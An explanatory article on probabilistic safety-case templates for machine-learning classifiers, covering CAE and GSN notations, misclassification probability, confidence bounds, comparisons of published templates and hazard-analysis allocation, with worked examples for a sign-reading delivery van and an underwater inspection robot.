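# Probabilistic safety argument templates for machine-learning classifiers

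## Safety cases, classifiers and failure probabilities

A probabilistic safety argument template is a reusable outline for arguing that a machine-learning classifier fails rarely enough to be used where its failures could hurt people. A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. Engineers train a classifier rather than writing its rules by hand. An algorithm adjusts its numerical parameters, often millions of them, until it labels most of a large set of example inputs correctly. The argument's main claim includes a confidence level and an upper limit on the probability of failure. For example, an assessor might be 95 per cent confident that the probability of a dangerous mislabelling on the next input is below one in 1,000.

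A driverless delivery van might use a classifier to recognise traffic signs. The classifier labels each camera image of a sign as, for example, "stop", "give way" or "speed limit 50", and the van's planning software acts on the label. If the classifier mislabels a stop sign as a speed limit, the van may drive into crossing traffic. Someone has to decide whether this happens rarely enough and be able to defend that decision to a regulator.

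### The safety case and who demands one

Engineers set out that defence in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, add that the argument should be comprehensive and withstand challenge. A safety case applies only to the stated use and environment, so a sound case for the van in one mild town does not justify running the same classifier on mountain roads in January.

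The law requires a safety case in some industries, and Dong and colleagues give British nuclear power as an example. Makers of driverless vehicles may soon need one too, because in June 2026 the United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle rules approved the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the regulation takes a safety-case approach and obliges manufacturers to show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk. The systems must also drive at least as safely as a competent human. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists China, the European Union, Japan and the United States among the regulation's supporters. Japan's representative explained that the drafts rely more on the safety case, safety management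 and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests, according to session notes reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The regulation was not yet in force in early December 2026. A United Nations notice of 30 July (2026) gives the parties to the underlying treaty six months to object, and the regulation will not take effect if more than one-fifth of them do.

Safety case templates vary in how much work they save. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021), a study for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, describes two extremes. One is like the standard form for a will, where the user only fills in names. The other is like a blank template in a word processor, which handles the routine layout and leaves the hard work to the user. For autonomous systems, Bloomfield and colleagues chose scaffolding: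 generic structures, with enough discussion of the issues that users can adapt them and explain their own reasoning. That seems right for the sign classifier. Users can fill in the name of the town, the required bound and the test results, but a good template also includes the awkward assumptions that earlier writers had to defend, so that the next writer has to defend them too.

### One small argument in two notations

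Safety engineers usually draw these arguments as diagrams, and two notations dominate. In Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), a claim is a statement about the system, evidence is the factual material at the bottom, and an argument is the reasoning that joins them. A side-claim justifies a step of that reasoning. Written out as text, a tiny CAE argument for the van might run:

- Claim 1: The sign classifier is acceptably safe in the van on the roads of Town A.
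- Argument: Give "acceptably safe" a measurable meaning.
- Side-claim: A misreading probability below one in 1,000 is low enough for the van as a whole.
- Claim 2: The probability that the classifier misreads the next sign in Town A is below one in 1,000.
- Argument: Test results support Claim 2 directly.
- Side-claim: The test images show the same mix of signs, weather and light that the van will meet.
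- Evidence: Record of a test on 5,000 sign images from Town A, with no misreadings.

Claim 1 is too vague for any test to support or refute, so Bloomfield and colleagues insist on developing such claims until they can be checked against evidence. CAE restricts each step in an argument to one of five "blocks", which researchers identified by studying real safety cases. The move from Claim 1 to Claim 2 is a concretion, because it makes part of the claim more precise. The move from Claim 2 to the test record is an evidence incorporation. The other three blocks are decomposition, which splits a claim into parts; substitution, which replaces a claim with one about an equivalent object; and calculation, which computes or proves a value.

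The other notation, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), came out of the University of York in the early 1990s. Its definition is now in SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), SCSC being the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British community organisation. GSN calls claims goals and refers to evidence through "solutions". The same argument becomes:

- Goal 1 (a rectangle): The sign classifier is acceptably safe in the van.
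- Context: Roads of Town A, all year round.
- Strategy (a parallelogram): Argument by comparing the misreading probability with a required bound.
- Justification (an oval marked J): The van's hazard analysis sets the bound at one in 1,000.
- Goal 2 (a rectangle): The probability that the classifier misreads the next sign is below one in 1,000.
- Assumption (an oval marked A): The test images show the same mix of signs, weather and light that the van will meet.
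- Solution (a circle): Record of a test on 5,000 sign images from Town A.

In the CAE version, the sentence about the test images is a side-claim, so somebody has to support it. In the GSN version it is an assumption, which the author deliberately leaves unsupported, and everything beneath it in the diagram depends on it. A careful GSN author can instead make it a goal and argue for it. CAE doesn't stop a careless author from leaving it out, and Bloomfield and colleagues admit that outlines often omit side-claims for brevity, though a real case has to include them. Neither notation makes an argument true, as SCSC itself points out about GSN. Diagrams are useful mostly because they make the reasoning easier to challenge.

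SCSC's GSN standard uses the word "template" more narrowly than Bloomfield and colleagues do. A template argument in the standard is fully developed, and a set of data fills every blank, which suits an argument that is repeated for dozens of requirements. In the standard, a looser reusable structure is a "pattern", and most of the templates for classifiers are patterns in this sense.

### Why the claim is a probability

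In conventional software assurance, engineers write down what the software must do, break each requirement into smaller ones, trace each to the code that implements it, and test that code. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, note that ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, calls for this kind of evidence for single software components, from written safety requirements to unit tests. A sign classifier has little to trace, because nobody can fully specify how a stop sign looks in every light and at every angle, and no line of code or single parameter implements "recognise a stop sign". The training images partly stand in for the missing specification, but Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, observe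 that a dataset describes the problem incompletely at best. Once trained, the classifier will normally give the same answer to the same image every time. Its failures still look random to an engineer who cannot predict which images will arrive or which ones it will misread, so probability is the natural way to describe them. Zhao and colleagues concede that engineers still dispute the use of failure probabilities for ordinary software, and that the features of learned components that call for a probability also make it very hard to estimate one.

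### Demands, the operational profile and the pmi

For systems that run continuously, such as flight control software, safety engineers count failures per hour or some other unit of time. Other systems, such as the emergency shutdown system of a nuclear plant, act only when called on. Each call is a demand, and engineers measure the probability of failure on demand (pfd), which is the chance that the system fails on a randomly chosen demand. Zhao and colleagues treat a classifier as an on-demand system in which each camera image is a demand.

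Salako and Muhammad study a monitor that allows or blocks a driverless car's planned manoeuvre. They count each call to the classifier, rather than each sensor reading, as one demand, and add that successive calls may be linked. If low sun makes the van's classifier misread a sign in one frame, it will probably misread the next frame too, so thirty frames of one sign carry much less information than frames of thirty different signs. The usual mathematics assumes that demands are independent, which is only approximately true on the road.

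"Randomly chosen" has to mean chosen according to some distribution, and that distribution is the operational profile. It gives the probability that each possible input is the next one the component meets in use. With it, Dong and colleagues define the probability of misclassification per random input (pmi), which is the pfd of a classifier:

pmi = ∫ I(x) · Op(x) dx

Here x is an input, and the integral runs over all possible inputs. I(x) equals 1 if the classifier gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right. Op(x) is the operational profile, in the form of a probability density. Where the possible inputs form a discrete set, a sum replaces the integral:

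pmi = Σ I(x) · Op(x)

The pmi is the sum of the probabilities of all the inputs that the classifier gets wrong. One can also read it as the proportion of errors the classifier would approach over an endless run of independent inputs from the profile. Machine-learning researchers call this quantity generalisation error, and Zhao and colleagues use the two terms interchangeably when every error counts as 1.

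Nobody can list every image, so the table groups sign images into four types to show how the sum behaves. It uses invented figures for one classifier in two places. Each contribution is a type's misreading rate multiplied by that type's share of demands.

| Type of image | Misreadings per million images of this type | Share in Town A | Contribution to pmi, per million | Share on a mountain route | Contribution to pmi, per million |
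|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 10 | 70% | 7 | 30% | 3 |
| Rain | 100 | 9% | 9 | 10% | 10 |
| Night | 200 | 20% | 40 | 40% | 80 |
| Snow on the sign | 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 20% | 2,000 |
| All images | | 100% | 156 | 100% | 2,093 |

The same classifier has a pmi of about 0.00016 in the town and 0.0021 on the mountain, thirteen times higher. It therefore meets a required bound of one in 1,000 in the town but not on the mountain, so a pmi is meaningless without a profile. A test set with equal numbers of all four types would give an error rate of about 0.0026, which is wrong for both places.

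Rare inputs can also cause most of the misreadings. Snowy signs make up one per cent of demands in Town A but cause nearly two-thirds of its misreadings. If their true share were two per cent, and the share of clear daylight were one percentage point lower, the pmi would rise from 156 to about 256 per million. An assessor who estimates the profile from collected images therefore needs accurate frequencies for uncommon conditions. Salako and Muhammad reduce this problem by limiting the claim to a narrow set of operating conditions, such as city driving on a dry day, near an intersection with signals, at 10 to 15 metres per second and with one version of the software.

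Defining the indicator I(x) also involves choosing which errors count as failures. In Dong and colleagues' traffic-light example, labelling a red light green is dangerous, while labelling a green light red mostly hurts performance. For a safety claim, I(x) should equal 1 only for the dangerous errors. The test records must then distinguish these from other errors, and they often do not. In one of Salako and Muhammad's illustrations, a log of 50,000 decisions contains two needless interventions and two missed dangers. A coarser log would show four failures without distinguishing the two types, and they find that even an assessor who tries to use such a log cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

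### Robustness and astuteness

Much of the testing of classifiers measures robustness rather than the pmi. Robustness is the degree to which the output stays the same under small changes to the input. For example, a tester takes a photograph of a stop sign and considers a small region around it, usually all the images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a set amount. If an image in that region gets a different label from the original, researchers call it an adversarial example.

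Robustness can be a yes-or-no property (does the region contain any adversarial example?) or a probability (how likely is one?). Dong and colleagues adopt the probability. For a region η and a label y, they define

R(η, y) = ∫ I(the classifier labels x as y) · Op(x | η) dx

where the integral runs over the region and Op(x | η) is the operational profile within it. A value of 1 means that practically every image the component would meet in that region gets the label y.

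The definition does not require y to be correct. Dong and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that answers "dog" to every input. It is perfectly robust, because no change to an image alters its answer, but if dogs appear in a tenth of the images it receives, its pmi is 0.9. The van's classifier could have the same fault on a smaller scale if it read one faded stop sign, and every slight variation of that image, as "speed limit 50". The van would not stop, even though the classifier's robustness to that label would be 1.

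Astuteness removes the problem by fixing y as the true label, so that a stable wrong answer counts as a failure. For the faded stop sign, astuteness is 0. Astuteness is also the classifier's reliability within the region, so 1 minus astuteness is the probability of misclassifying an input that falls there. The pmi is the sum of these local probabilities, each weighted by how often the van meets that region, as with the four rows of the table. Plain robustness scores do not add up to a misclassification probability, and a high score cannot support a reliability claim until somebody has checked the labels.

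### Chance in the world and doubt about its value

The pmi describes chance in the world, or aleatory uncertainty. It has a definite value for a given classifier and profile, whether or not anyone knows it. An assessor never knows that value exactly, and this doubt is epistemic uncertainty. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a claim that the pfd is below 10⁻⁴, or one failure in 10,000 demands. The assessor may be unsure whether the claim is true because of an imperfect understanding of the work behind it. Tests and good development records can reduce that doubt without changing the pfd.

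A claim therefore needs a bound on the pmi and a confidence that the bound holds. If the true pmi were one in 1,000, the classifier would still classify 100 random images without an error about 90 per cent of the time, so a clean run of that length is very weak evidence. It would classify 5,000 images without an error less than one per cent of the time. Under a common statistical rule, the confidence in a bound is one minus the probability of such a clean run if the pmi were exactly at the bound. By that rule, the 5,000 clean images from Town A support tighter bounds with less confidence, falling from about 99 per cent for one in 1,000 to about 92 per cent for one in 2,000 and only 63 per cent for one in 5,000.

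An assessor can combine both uncertainties in an average, the expected pfd, which Zhao and colleagues list as one possible form of result. The average does not show how confident the assessor is that the classifier meets a given bound. Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent sure that the pmi is one in 10,000 but thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that something has gone badly wrong and it is one in 100. The expected pmi is 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00109, nearly eleven times the value the assessor thinks most likely, and almost all of it comes from the 10 per cent doubt. A colleague who knows that the pmi is 0.00109 has the same average but is certain that the classifier fails a bound of one in 1,000, which the first assessor is 90 per cent confident it meets. More testing could resolve the first assessor's doubt, but the colleague would need a better classifier or an easier road to meet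 the bound.

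## How the templates lay out their claims

A van can be unsafe even when its classifier has a low pmi, because the brakes may fail, the camera may ice over, or the planning software may fail to act on a correct label. A safety case therefore has to connect the pmi to the rest of the system. Dong and colleagues do this with a CAE template that starts with a claim about the whole system and works down, one block at a time, to a bound on the pmi.

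### From the whole system to one component

The top claim is that the system is acceptably safe, and the author attaches a description of the system and of where it will operate. Dong and colleagues replace this claim with the more easily tested claim that the system meets all its safety requirements. They call this step a substitution, and its side-claim is that a system that meets these requirements is acceptably safe.

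The support for that side-claim comes from Bloomfield and colleagues, who argue that the requirements must be well-defined, complete and valid. A well-defined requirement is unambiguous, and somebody can check whether the system meets it. A complete set covers every safety issue, and a valid set would reduce the risk to an acceptable level. For the van, "misread fewer than one stop sign in 1,000" is well-defined. A list that omits temporary signs at roadworks is incomplete, and a list that allows one misread stop sign in ten is not valid.

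The name "substitution" is slightly loose here. A substitution normally moves a claim to an equivalent object, but here the object stays the same and the wording becomes more precise, as in a concretion. The definition in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) fits better. That paper applies CAE blocks to arguments that advanced general-purpose models are unable to help with cyberattacks, and it defines substitution as replacing a claim with a similar one that is easier to assess. Under either name, the author has to explain in the side-claim why the replacement is good enough.

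Dong and colleagues then split the claim about requirements in two ways. They separate meeting the requirements at deployment from continuing to meet them later, and they separate numerical requirements from non-numerical ones, such as a requirement that the van's operator have a procedure for software updates. Each split needs a side-claim that its two parts cover the whole claim. From here on, they pursue only the numerical requirements.

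Another decomposition uses a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into an accident, to divide each numerical requirement among the components. If the van may run through only a limited number of stop signs, the tree divides that allowance among the camera, the classifier, the planner and the brakes. The side-claim is that the fault-tree study is good enough. This is important because if the tree omits one route to an accident, the van could be unsafe even when every component stays within its share. Dong and colleagues illustrate the method but leave the full argument for this side-claim out of scope.

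### From the object detector to the pmi

In this template the learned component is an object detector, a program that finds objects in an image and classifies them. At this level, Dong and colleagues replace the claim that the detector is safe enough with the claim that it has every property that safety depends on. The side-claim is that the list of properties is complete. To support it, they suggest property-based requirements, a method in which engineers use structured or formal language to write each requirement as a property of some part of the system. They then develop only one property, reliability.

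Next, the templates split reliability by function. When an object comes into view, the detector must label it correctly, locate it correctly in the image (localisation), and do both in time. It must then follow the object from frame to frame (tracking). This split needs a side-claim that every dangerous failure of the detector belongs to one of these four functions.

For classification, a concretion turns "reliable" into a number:

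Pr(pmi ≤ p_req) ≥ 1 − α

Here p_req is the required bound, derived from the fault tree, and α is the most doubt the assessor will accept. If α is 0.05, the assessor must be at least 95 per cent confident that the pmi is within the bound. The side-claim is that this inequality correctly expresses the van's requirement for its classifier.

Below the inequality, Dong and colleagues support the number with a four-step calculation based on robustness tests and expected use. They write each modelling assumption as a side-claim, which anyone writing a real case must justify for their application. They then use evidence incorporation to link the datasets and test results to the figures used in the calculation.

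### Which errors and which images count

The inequality means little until the author defines "misclassification" and "input", and Dong and colleagues restrict both. They count only safety-related misclassifications. Separating dangerous errors from harmless ones takes care. A van that reads "speed limit 50" as "speed limit 30" only drives slowly, but if it reads the sign as "stop", it may brake hard in front of a lorry. The author should therefore take the list of dangerous errors from the hazard analysis, not draw it up after seeing the test results.

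An input is the image frame that captures the "birth" of an object in the camera's view. Dong and colleagues suggest, for example, that an object is born when it first covers more than a set number of pixels. Each sign the van approaches then supplies one input, however long it stays in view. This is meant to make the inputs close to independent, since consecutive frames of the same sign are not.

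Suppose the van passes 50 signs on a test drive, films each for 100 frames and misreads none. An assessor who counts each frame as a trial has 5,000 clean trials and, by the rule for clean runs in the previous section, about 99 per cent confidence that the pmi is below one in 1,000. Counting each sign as a trial gives only 50 clean trials and about 5 per cent confidence, which is much nearer the truth. The van would have to pass about 4,600 signs without a dangerous error to reach 99 per cent confidence.

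Counting frames also changes what the assessor measures, because the error rate per frame gives the most weight to the signs that stay in view longest, and time in view has little to do with how many signs the van must obey. If the van waits in traffic for a minute beside one clean stop sign, a camera running at 30 frames a second records 1,800 frames of it, as many as the van would collect from 18 signs on the test drive.

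Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, studies a detector that helps warn pilots of "No Entry" signs while an aircraft taxis. The fault tree allows a probability of missed signs of four in 10,000 per flight, which Pai halves to get a per-sign target because a flight has two signs on average. The detector looks at 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign, and the software confirms the sign if enough of them, in any order, contain a detection. Pai then uses the per-sign target to derive how many detections are enough and what probability of a miss is tolerable in a single image.

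Dependence between errors in images of the same sign can greatly raise the failure rate per sign. For example, a detector might miss a sign in one image out of ten, and the software might require at least six detections in 12 images to confirm the sign. If the misses were independent, the software would fail to confirm about one sign in 20,000. With the same error rate per image, it would fail to confirm one sign in ten if glare hid each sign in either all 12 images or none.

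*The missing link* (2021), a safety case for the perception components of driverless cars, deals with this gap with an explicit formula. The dangerous events are sequences of errors. For instance, if the software repeatedly misplaces an oncoming car, the vehicle may miscalculate that car's speed and turn left across its path. But the perception component works on single frames, so the case includes a "linking expression" that bounds the probability of a dangerous sequence using the probabilities of single-frame error patterns. The expression can vary with driving conditions, which can change how the errors are related. Dong and colleagues don't need such a formula for classification because they count one frame per object, but their tracking claim must then cover whatever happens after that frame.

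In its birth frame, a sign has only just reached the pixel threshold, so it is small and distant and probably harder to read than it would be from ten metres away. The test images must be birth frames too, since a library of sharp close-ups would overstate the classifier's accuracy. A higher threshold would make the signs easier to read but leave the van less time to react, so the choice of threshold affects both the classification claim and the timing claim. Two signs on one post may also reach the threshold in the same frame. In a study of a simulated underwater robot, Dong and colleagues filtered out images with more than one label for simplicity. That is reasonable in a demonstration, but in a safety case it would remove real demands from the test.

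Even birth frames are only roughly independent, because ten signs along a foggy road are all seen through the same fog. Zhao and colleagues report a belief among researchers that dependence between successive demands has a negligible effect when failures are rare or absent, but they add that the question needs further, preferably conservative, study. That belief may be reasonable for ten different signs in fog, but it can hardly extend to 100 frames of the same sign.

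### The bottom half filled in for the sign classifier

This example uses invented figures to fill in the lower part of the template for the van. The hazard analysis allows one dangerous misreading per 1,000 signs, and the assessor wants 95 per cent confidence. The developers tested the classifier on 5,000 birth frames from Town A, and it got 12 wrong. It read "speed limit 50" as "speed limit 30" in ten of them and "give way" as "stop" in the other two. The hazard analysis classes both errors as harmless.

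- Claim: The sign detector is safe enough in the van on the roads of Town A.
- Argument (substitution): Replace "safe enough" with a list of properties that the detector must have.
- Side-claim: The list includes every property of the detector that affects safety.
- Claim: The detector is reliable. (Security and interpretability: undeveloped.)
- Argument (decomposition): Split reliability into classification, localisation, timing and tracking.
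- Side-claim: Every dangerous failure of the detector belongs to one of these functions.
- Claim: The detector labels signs reliably when they first appear. (Localisation, timing and tracking: undeveloped.)
- Argument (concretion): Express reliable labelling as a bound on the pmi.
- Side-claim: The bound and the list of dangerous errors come from the van's hazard analysis, and a sign is born when it first covers 400 pixels.
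- Claim: With at least 95 per cent confidence, the pmi is below one in 1,000.
- Argument (calculation): Work out how likely so clean a test would be if the pmi were exactly one in 1,000.
- Side-claim: The 5,000 frames are independent draws from the van's operational profile, and the van will run the same version of the classifier.
- Claim: The classifier made no dangerous error on 5,000 birth frames from Town A.
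- Argument (evidence incorporation): The test record shows this directly.
- Side-claim: The record is trustworthy, and people checked the true labels.
- Evidence: Test record, with the image, true label and classifier's label for each sign.

The rule for clean runs gives about 99 per cent confidence after 5,000 inputs without a dangerous error, so the claim passes comfortably.

The claim passes only because of the list of harmless errors. All 12 errors together amount to 2.4 in 1,000, well over the bound. If the hazard analysts decided that stopping without warning at a "give way" sign is dangerous after all, the record would contain two dangerous errors. Confidence would drop to about 88 per cent and the claim would fail, even though the classifier and the test had not changed.

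The side-claim about independent draws also needs careful checking. If the developers collected the 5,000 frames by driving past the same 50 signs 100 times, the frames don't represent what the van will see in the town, unless it will only drive that route. A reviewer couldn't learn this from the bound and the confidence alone, but would know from the side-claim to ask how the developers collected the frames.

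The example uses a plain run of tests to keep the arithmetic short. An author could instead use the robustness-based calculation of Dong and colleagues. The claims above it would stay the same, but the side-claims beneath it would be different and more numerous.

### What the 2021–22 template leaves undeveloped

Dong and colleagues call their template complete "vertically", because it runs from the top claim down to the test evidence, but incomplete "horizontally", because many branches stop early. They say some claims are missing because other researchers have already studied them, and others because they are hard to argue in general and need expert judgement case by case.

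The missing branches include localisation, timing and tracking, three of the detector's four functions. For localisation, Dong and colleagues mention a usual measure, the overlap between the box that the detector draws around an object and the true box. For timing, they suggest a limit on the number of frames after the object first appears. They do not develop a probability for any of the three. In the workshop slides *Reliability Assessment For DL Classifiers & An Assurance Framework for LES*, co-author Zhao (2021) says that each function needs its own reliability model.

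The templates also leave security and interpretability undeveloped, although putting tape on a stop sign to fool the classifier threatens safety too. They do the same with factors outside the trained model, such as the quality of the ordinary code and the competence of the development team. Dong and colleagues leave these to conventional methods but agree that a real safety case must include them.

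If the detector misses a sign entirely, it produces no label, so the failure may not appear in a record of misclassifications, yet missing a stop sign is as bad as mislabelling it. Such failures seem to belong under the timing claim, since a detector that never reports a sign has missed the deadline, but that claim is undeveloped. An author who fills in only the classification branch could therefore report an excellent pmi for a detector that overlooks one stop sign in 50. Pai's aviation target, by contrast, applies to this kind of failure.

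Accounting for the missing functions also tightens the limit on classification errors. If the detector as a whole may fail dangerously on one sign in 1,000, and the author divides this allowance equally among the four functions, classification may fail dangerously on only one in 4,000. The 5,000 frames in the example, with no dangerous errors, would support that bound with only 71 per cent confidence. Confidence in the whole argument also falls as claims accumulate. If an assessor is 95 per cent confident in each of four claims, the confidence that all four are true could be as low as 80 per cent.

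### The 2020 template of Zhao and colleagues

The earlier template by Zhao and colleagues uses GSN. Its top goal covers only the classifier, a deep neural network, and states that the network is sufficiently safe. They divide the argument by safety-related property and develop the part on reliability, where the goal is that the pfd is below a required bound with a stated confidence. They derive this confidence using conservative Bayesian inference, which starts from the limited prior beliefs an assessor can justify and assumes the worst about the rest.

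This goal rests on prior knowledge from the network's development and verification, and on operational data about how it performs in use or in realistic tests. A separate goal covers the assumptions of the statistical model, including that demands are independent. Zhao and colleagues treat each camera image as a demand and leave the assessor to judge how much the independence assumption matters. Dong and colleagues build independence into the definition of an input, which is safer because a hurried author is more likely to skip an assumption than a definition.

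The template has no claims about the vehicle. Zhao and colleagues say that the required bound should come from the larger system, but whoever uses the template has to supply it from outside. They also leave interpretability, fairness and privacy undeveloped, though they suggest giving each property its own probability and handling it in the same way. For interpretability, this would be the probability that the explanation of the network's answer to a random input agrees with a human's explanation.

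### The component and monitor templates of Bloomfield and colleagues

Bloomfield and colleagues offer a component template with a more open claim, "Sensor has property P". The user decides what P is, such as a bound on the pmi or a speed of response. The user first separates the learned functions from conventional matters that ordinary bench tests can settle, such as how well the hardware withstands heat and humidity.

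Confidence in the learned functions comes from two branches of the argument. One covers development, with claims about the algorithm, software tools, data and training process. The other covers trials, which can range from pure simulation, through real hardware in a simulated world, to test tracks and public roads. A side-claim must justify how the confidence from the two branches is combined. Bloomfield and colleagues call this side-claim extremely important and technically challenging, and point to conservative Bayesian inference as one approach.

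Their monitor template is for a sensor that isn't good enough on its own. It decomposes the claim about the subsystem into claims about the sensor, guards that detect trouble and recovery actions that respond to it. On the van, an environmental guard might detect fog too thick for the camera. A health guard might detect that tiny changes to an image alter the classifier's label, and a behaviour guard might reject "speed limit 120" in a town centre. The recovery action might be to slow down or stop. In their example, Bloomfield and colleagues keep machine learning out of the guards so that engineers can verify them with traditional methods.

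The side-claim in the monitor template is that the sensor, guards and recovery actions together achieve what the subsystem needs. Dependence is again the main threat. In one example claim, two cameras each detect 85 per cent of vehicles, and the probability that both miss a vehicle is about 2 per cent. That figure is 0.15 × 0.15, which assumes that the cameras fail independently. If low sun blinds both cameras at once, the probability could be as high as 15 per cent. A guard that uses the same camera feed as the sensor has the same weakness.

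Bloomfield and colleagues also list claims that they thought plausible for the sensors of 2021, although they call some of their examples speculative. One is that a system correctly identifies 95 per cent of traffic lights in the city of Vitoria, with 60 per cent confidence. This allows an error rate 50 times higher than the van's bound of one in 1,000, with far less confidence. They add that the study behind the figure gave little detail about the test conditions, so a reader cannot tell what operational profile it applies to. Another example is that a system identifies 80 per cent of pedestrians who are visible for at least one second. The percentage is poor, but it is good that the claim is about people rather than frames, just as Dong and colleagues count objects.

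| Template | Top claim | Claim about the learned component | Evidence it has a place for | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | The whole system is acceptably safe | The pmi is within the required bound, with confidence 1 − α | Hazard analysis, data on expected use, robustness tests | Localisation, timing, tracking, security, conventional parts |
| Zhao and colleagues | The neural network is sufficiently safe | The pfd is within the required bound, with a stated confidence | Development and verification records, operational data | Link to the vehicle, interpretability, fairness, privacy |
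| Bloomfield and colleagues, component | The sensor has property P | The learned functions meet their part of P | Development records, simulated and real trials | What P is, how to combine the two sources of confidence |
| Bloomfield and colleagues, monitor | The sensor, guards and recovery actions together have the required property | As in the component template | The component's own case, tests and design documents for the guards | Deliberate attacks, human takeover when the monitor fails |

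An author can combine the templates, as their creators partly do already. Dong and colleagues use the requirements argument of Bloomfield and colleagues near the top of their own template, and they present their robustness-based estimate as a source of prior knowledge for statistical studies of whole vehicles. The estimate could also provide prior knowledge about a single classifier in the template of Zhao and colleagues, with operational data added afterwards. The author would then have to keep the two sets of evidence separate. If the same 5,000 sign images went into both, the assessor would count them twice and be more confident than the tests justified.

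## Hazard analysis: where the required bound comes from

The earlier examples simply gave the van a required bound of one dangerous misreading in 1,000. In a real safety case, engineers must derive that number from the harm the whole system could cause. Dong and colleagues demonstrate the steps on a simulated underwater robot that inspects equipment such as pipelines and power cables.

### From guide words to a fault tree

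The robot follows a series of way-points, inspects the objects it recognises and docks in a cage. Such robots work close to oil rigs and wind turbines, so a collision could be expensive and polluting. Dong and colleagues first define a good mission as one in which the robot inspects every asset on its list, hits nothing, docks safely and keeps a minimum distance from each asset.

They then carry out a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry of the 1970s. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure for the same vehicle. A team of experts divides the system into nodes, such as components or data flows. For each node, they combine an attribute, such as "data value", with guide words such as "no", "less", "late" or "wrong". Each combination describes a deviation from the design,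 and the team works out what could cause it, what harm could follow and what would reduce the risk.

One row of Dong and colleagues' analysis deals with misclassification:

- Node: data flowing from object detection to obstacle avoidance and path planning
- Attribute and guide word: data value, wrong
- Cause: misclassification
- Consequences: erratic navigation, unsafe distance to assets, collision with assets, failed inspection
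- Mitigations: acoustic guidance, a minimum classifier reliability for critical objects, a greater distance when the vehicle is uncertain

The minimum reliability is another way of stating the required bound. Qi and colleagues' tables list it as "classifier reliability for critical objects >X", with no value for X. A HAZOP can show that the classifier needs a bound, but not how strict the bound should be.

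Qi and colleagues also apply guide words to the training process and to the inside of the network. A deviation in either, such as a wrong label on a training image, cannot hurt anyone directly, so they call the result a latent hazard. Tracing causes this far is useful because a team that finds careless labelling can correct the labels as well as require a lower pmi.

A deviation can have several causes and several consequences, which makes it hard to turn a HAZOP table straight into a fault tree. Dong and colleagues therefore first link causes to consequences in chains of events. One chain runs from misclassifying an asset, through three intermediate events, to losing the safe distance to it. In a vehicle with this software, such a chain might be:

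1. The classifier labels a gas canister as a floating ball.
2. The planning software receives the wrong label and allows too little clearance.
3. It sets a way-point too close to the canister.
4. The control software drives the thrusters towards that way-point.
5. The vehicle comes closer to the canister than the minimum safe distance.

Dong and colleagues require the vehicle to keep its distance "once an asset is detected and recognised". Read literally, this requirement lets a vehicle that never recognises the canister drift right up to it. A real safety case should define the hazard by the physical distance between the vehicle and the asset, whatever the classifier reports.

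Each chain then becomes one path in a fault tree. The top event is the loss of the safe distance, and the basic events are component failures. An OR gate joins failures when any one is enough, and an AND gate joins failures that must happen together. Engineers who know the probabilities of the basic events can calculate the probability of the top event. To set requirements, they instead fix a tolerable probability for the top event and try different component probabilities until they find a combination that the developers can achieve. This may take several rounds of retraining the classifier or improving other parts.

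Dong and colleagues show the structure of their tree but attach no probabilities to it in the main text. They later estimate the pmi of the vehicle's classifier, but without a required bound, a reader can't tell whether the estimate is low enough.

### A worked allocation

Invented figures can complete the calculation. Suppose the owner of the assets tolerates one loss of safe distance in 100,000 missions. Ten objects come into view on each mission, and each is one demand on the classifier. A distance guard stops the vehicle if it gets too close to something, but the guard fails in one case in 100. The vehicle loses its safe distance only if the classifier and the guard both fail on the same object, so an AND gate joins the two failures. If they are independent:

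probability of the hazard per mission ≈ 10 × pmi × 0.01

This must be no more than 0.00001, so the pmi may be at most 0.0001, or one in 10,000. The formula adds the chances for the ten objects, which is accurate enough when the chances are this small. It also assumes that nothing else can cause the hazard. A real tree has other branches, such as a broken thruster, and each accounts for part of the tolerable risk, leaving less for the classifier.

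The bound depends on every number in the formula. If the vehicle met 50 objects per mission, the pmi could be at most one in 50,000. If the guard failed in one case in 1,000, the pmi could be as high as one in 1,000. By the rule for clean runs, the classifier would then need about 3,000 independent demands without a dangerous error for 95 per cent confidence, instead of about 30,000. Improving the guard may therefore be cheaper than improving the classifier, although someone then has to show that the guard fails that rarely.

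### When the classifier and the guard fail together

Now suppose the guard fails in half of the cases where the classifier fails. With a pmi of one in 10,000, the probability of the hazard is 10 × 0.0001 × 0.5 = 0.0005 per mission. That is 50 losses of safe distance in 100,000 missions, or 50 times the target.

| Expected number in 100,000 missions (a million objects) | Independent failures | Guard fails in half of the classifier's failures |
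|---|---|---|
| Objects on which the classifier fails | 100 | 100 |
| Objects on which the guard would fail | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Objects on which both fail | 1 | 50 |

The first two rows are the same in both columns, so testing the classifier and the guard separately would not reveal the problem. Testing them together would reveal it only slowly, because a classifier with this pmi would fail about three times in 30,000 demands, far too few to show how often the guard fails with it.

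Hard inputs are a common cause of such joint failures. Suppose that silt clouds the water around one object in 100, and that the guard measures distance with cameras. If the guard fails on every clouded object and no others, its average failure rate is one in 100. But if half of the classifier's errors also happen in silt, the guard will fail in half of the cases where the classifier does, even though neither component affects the other.

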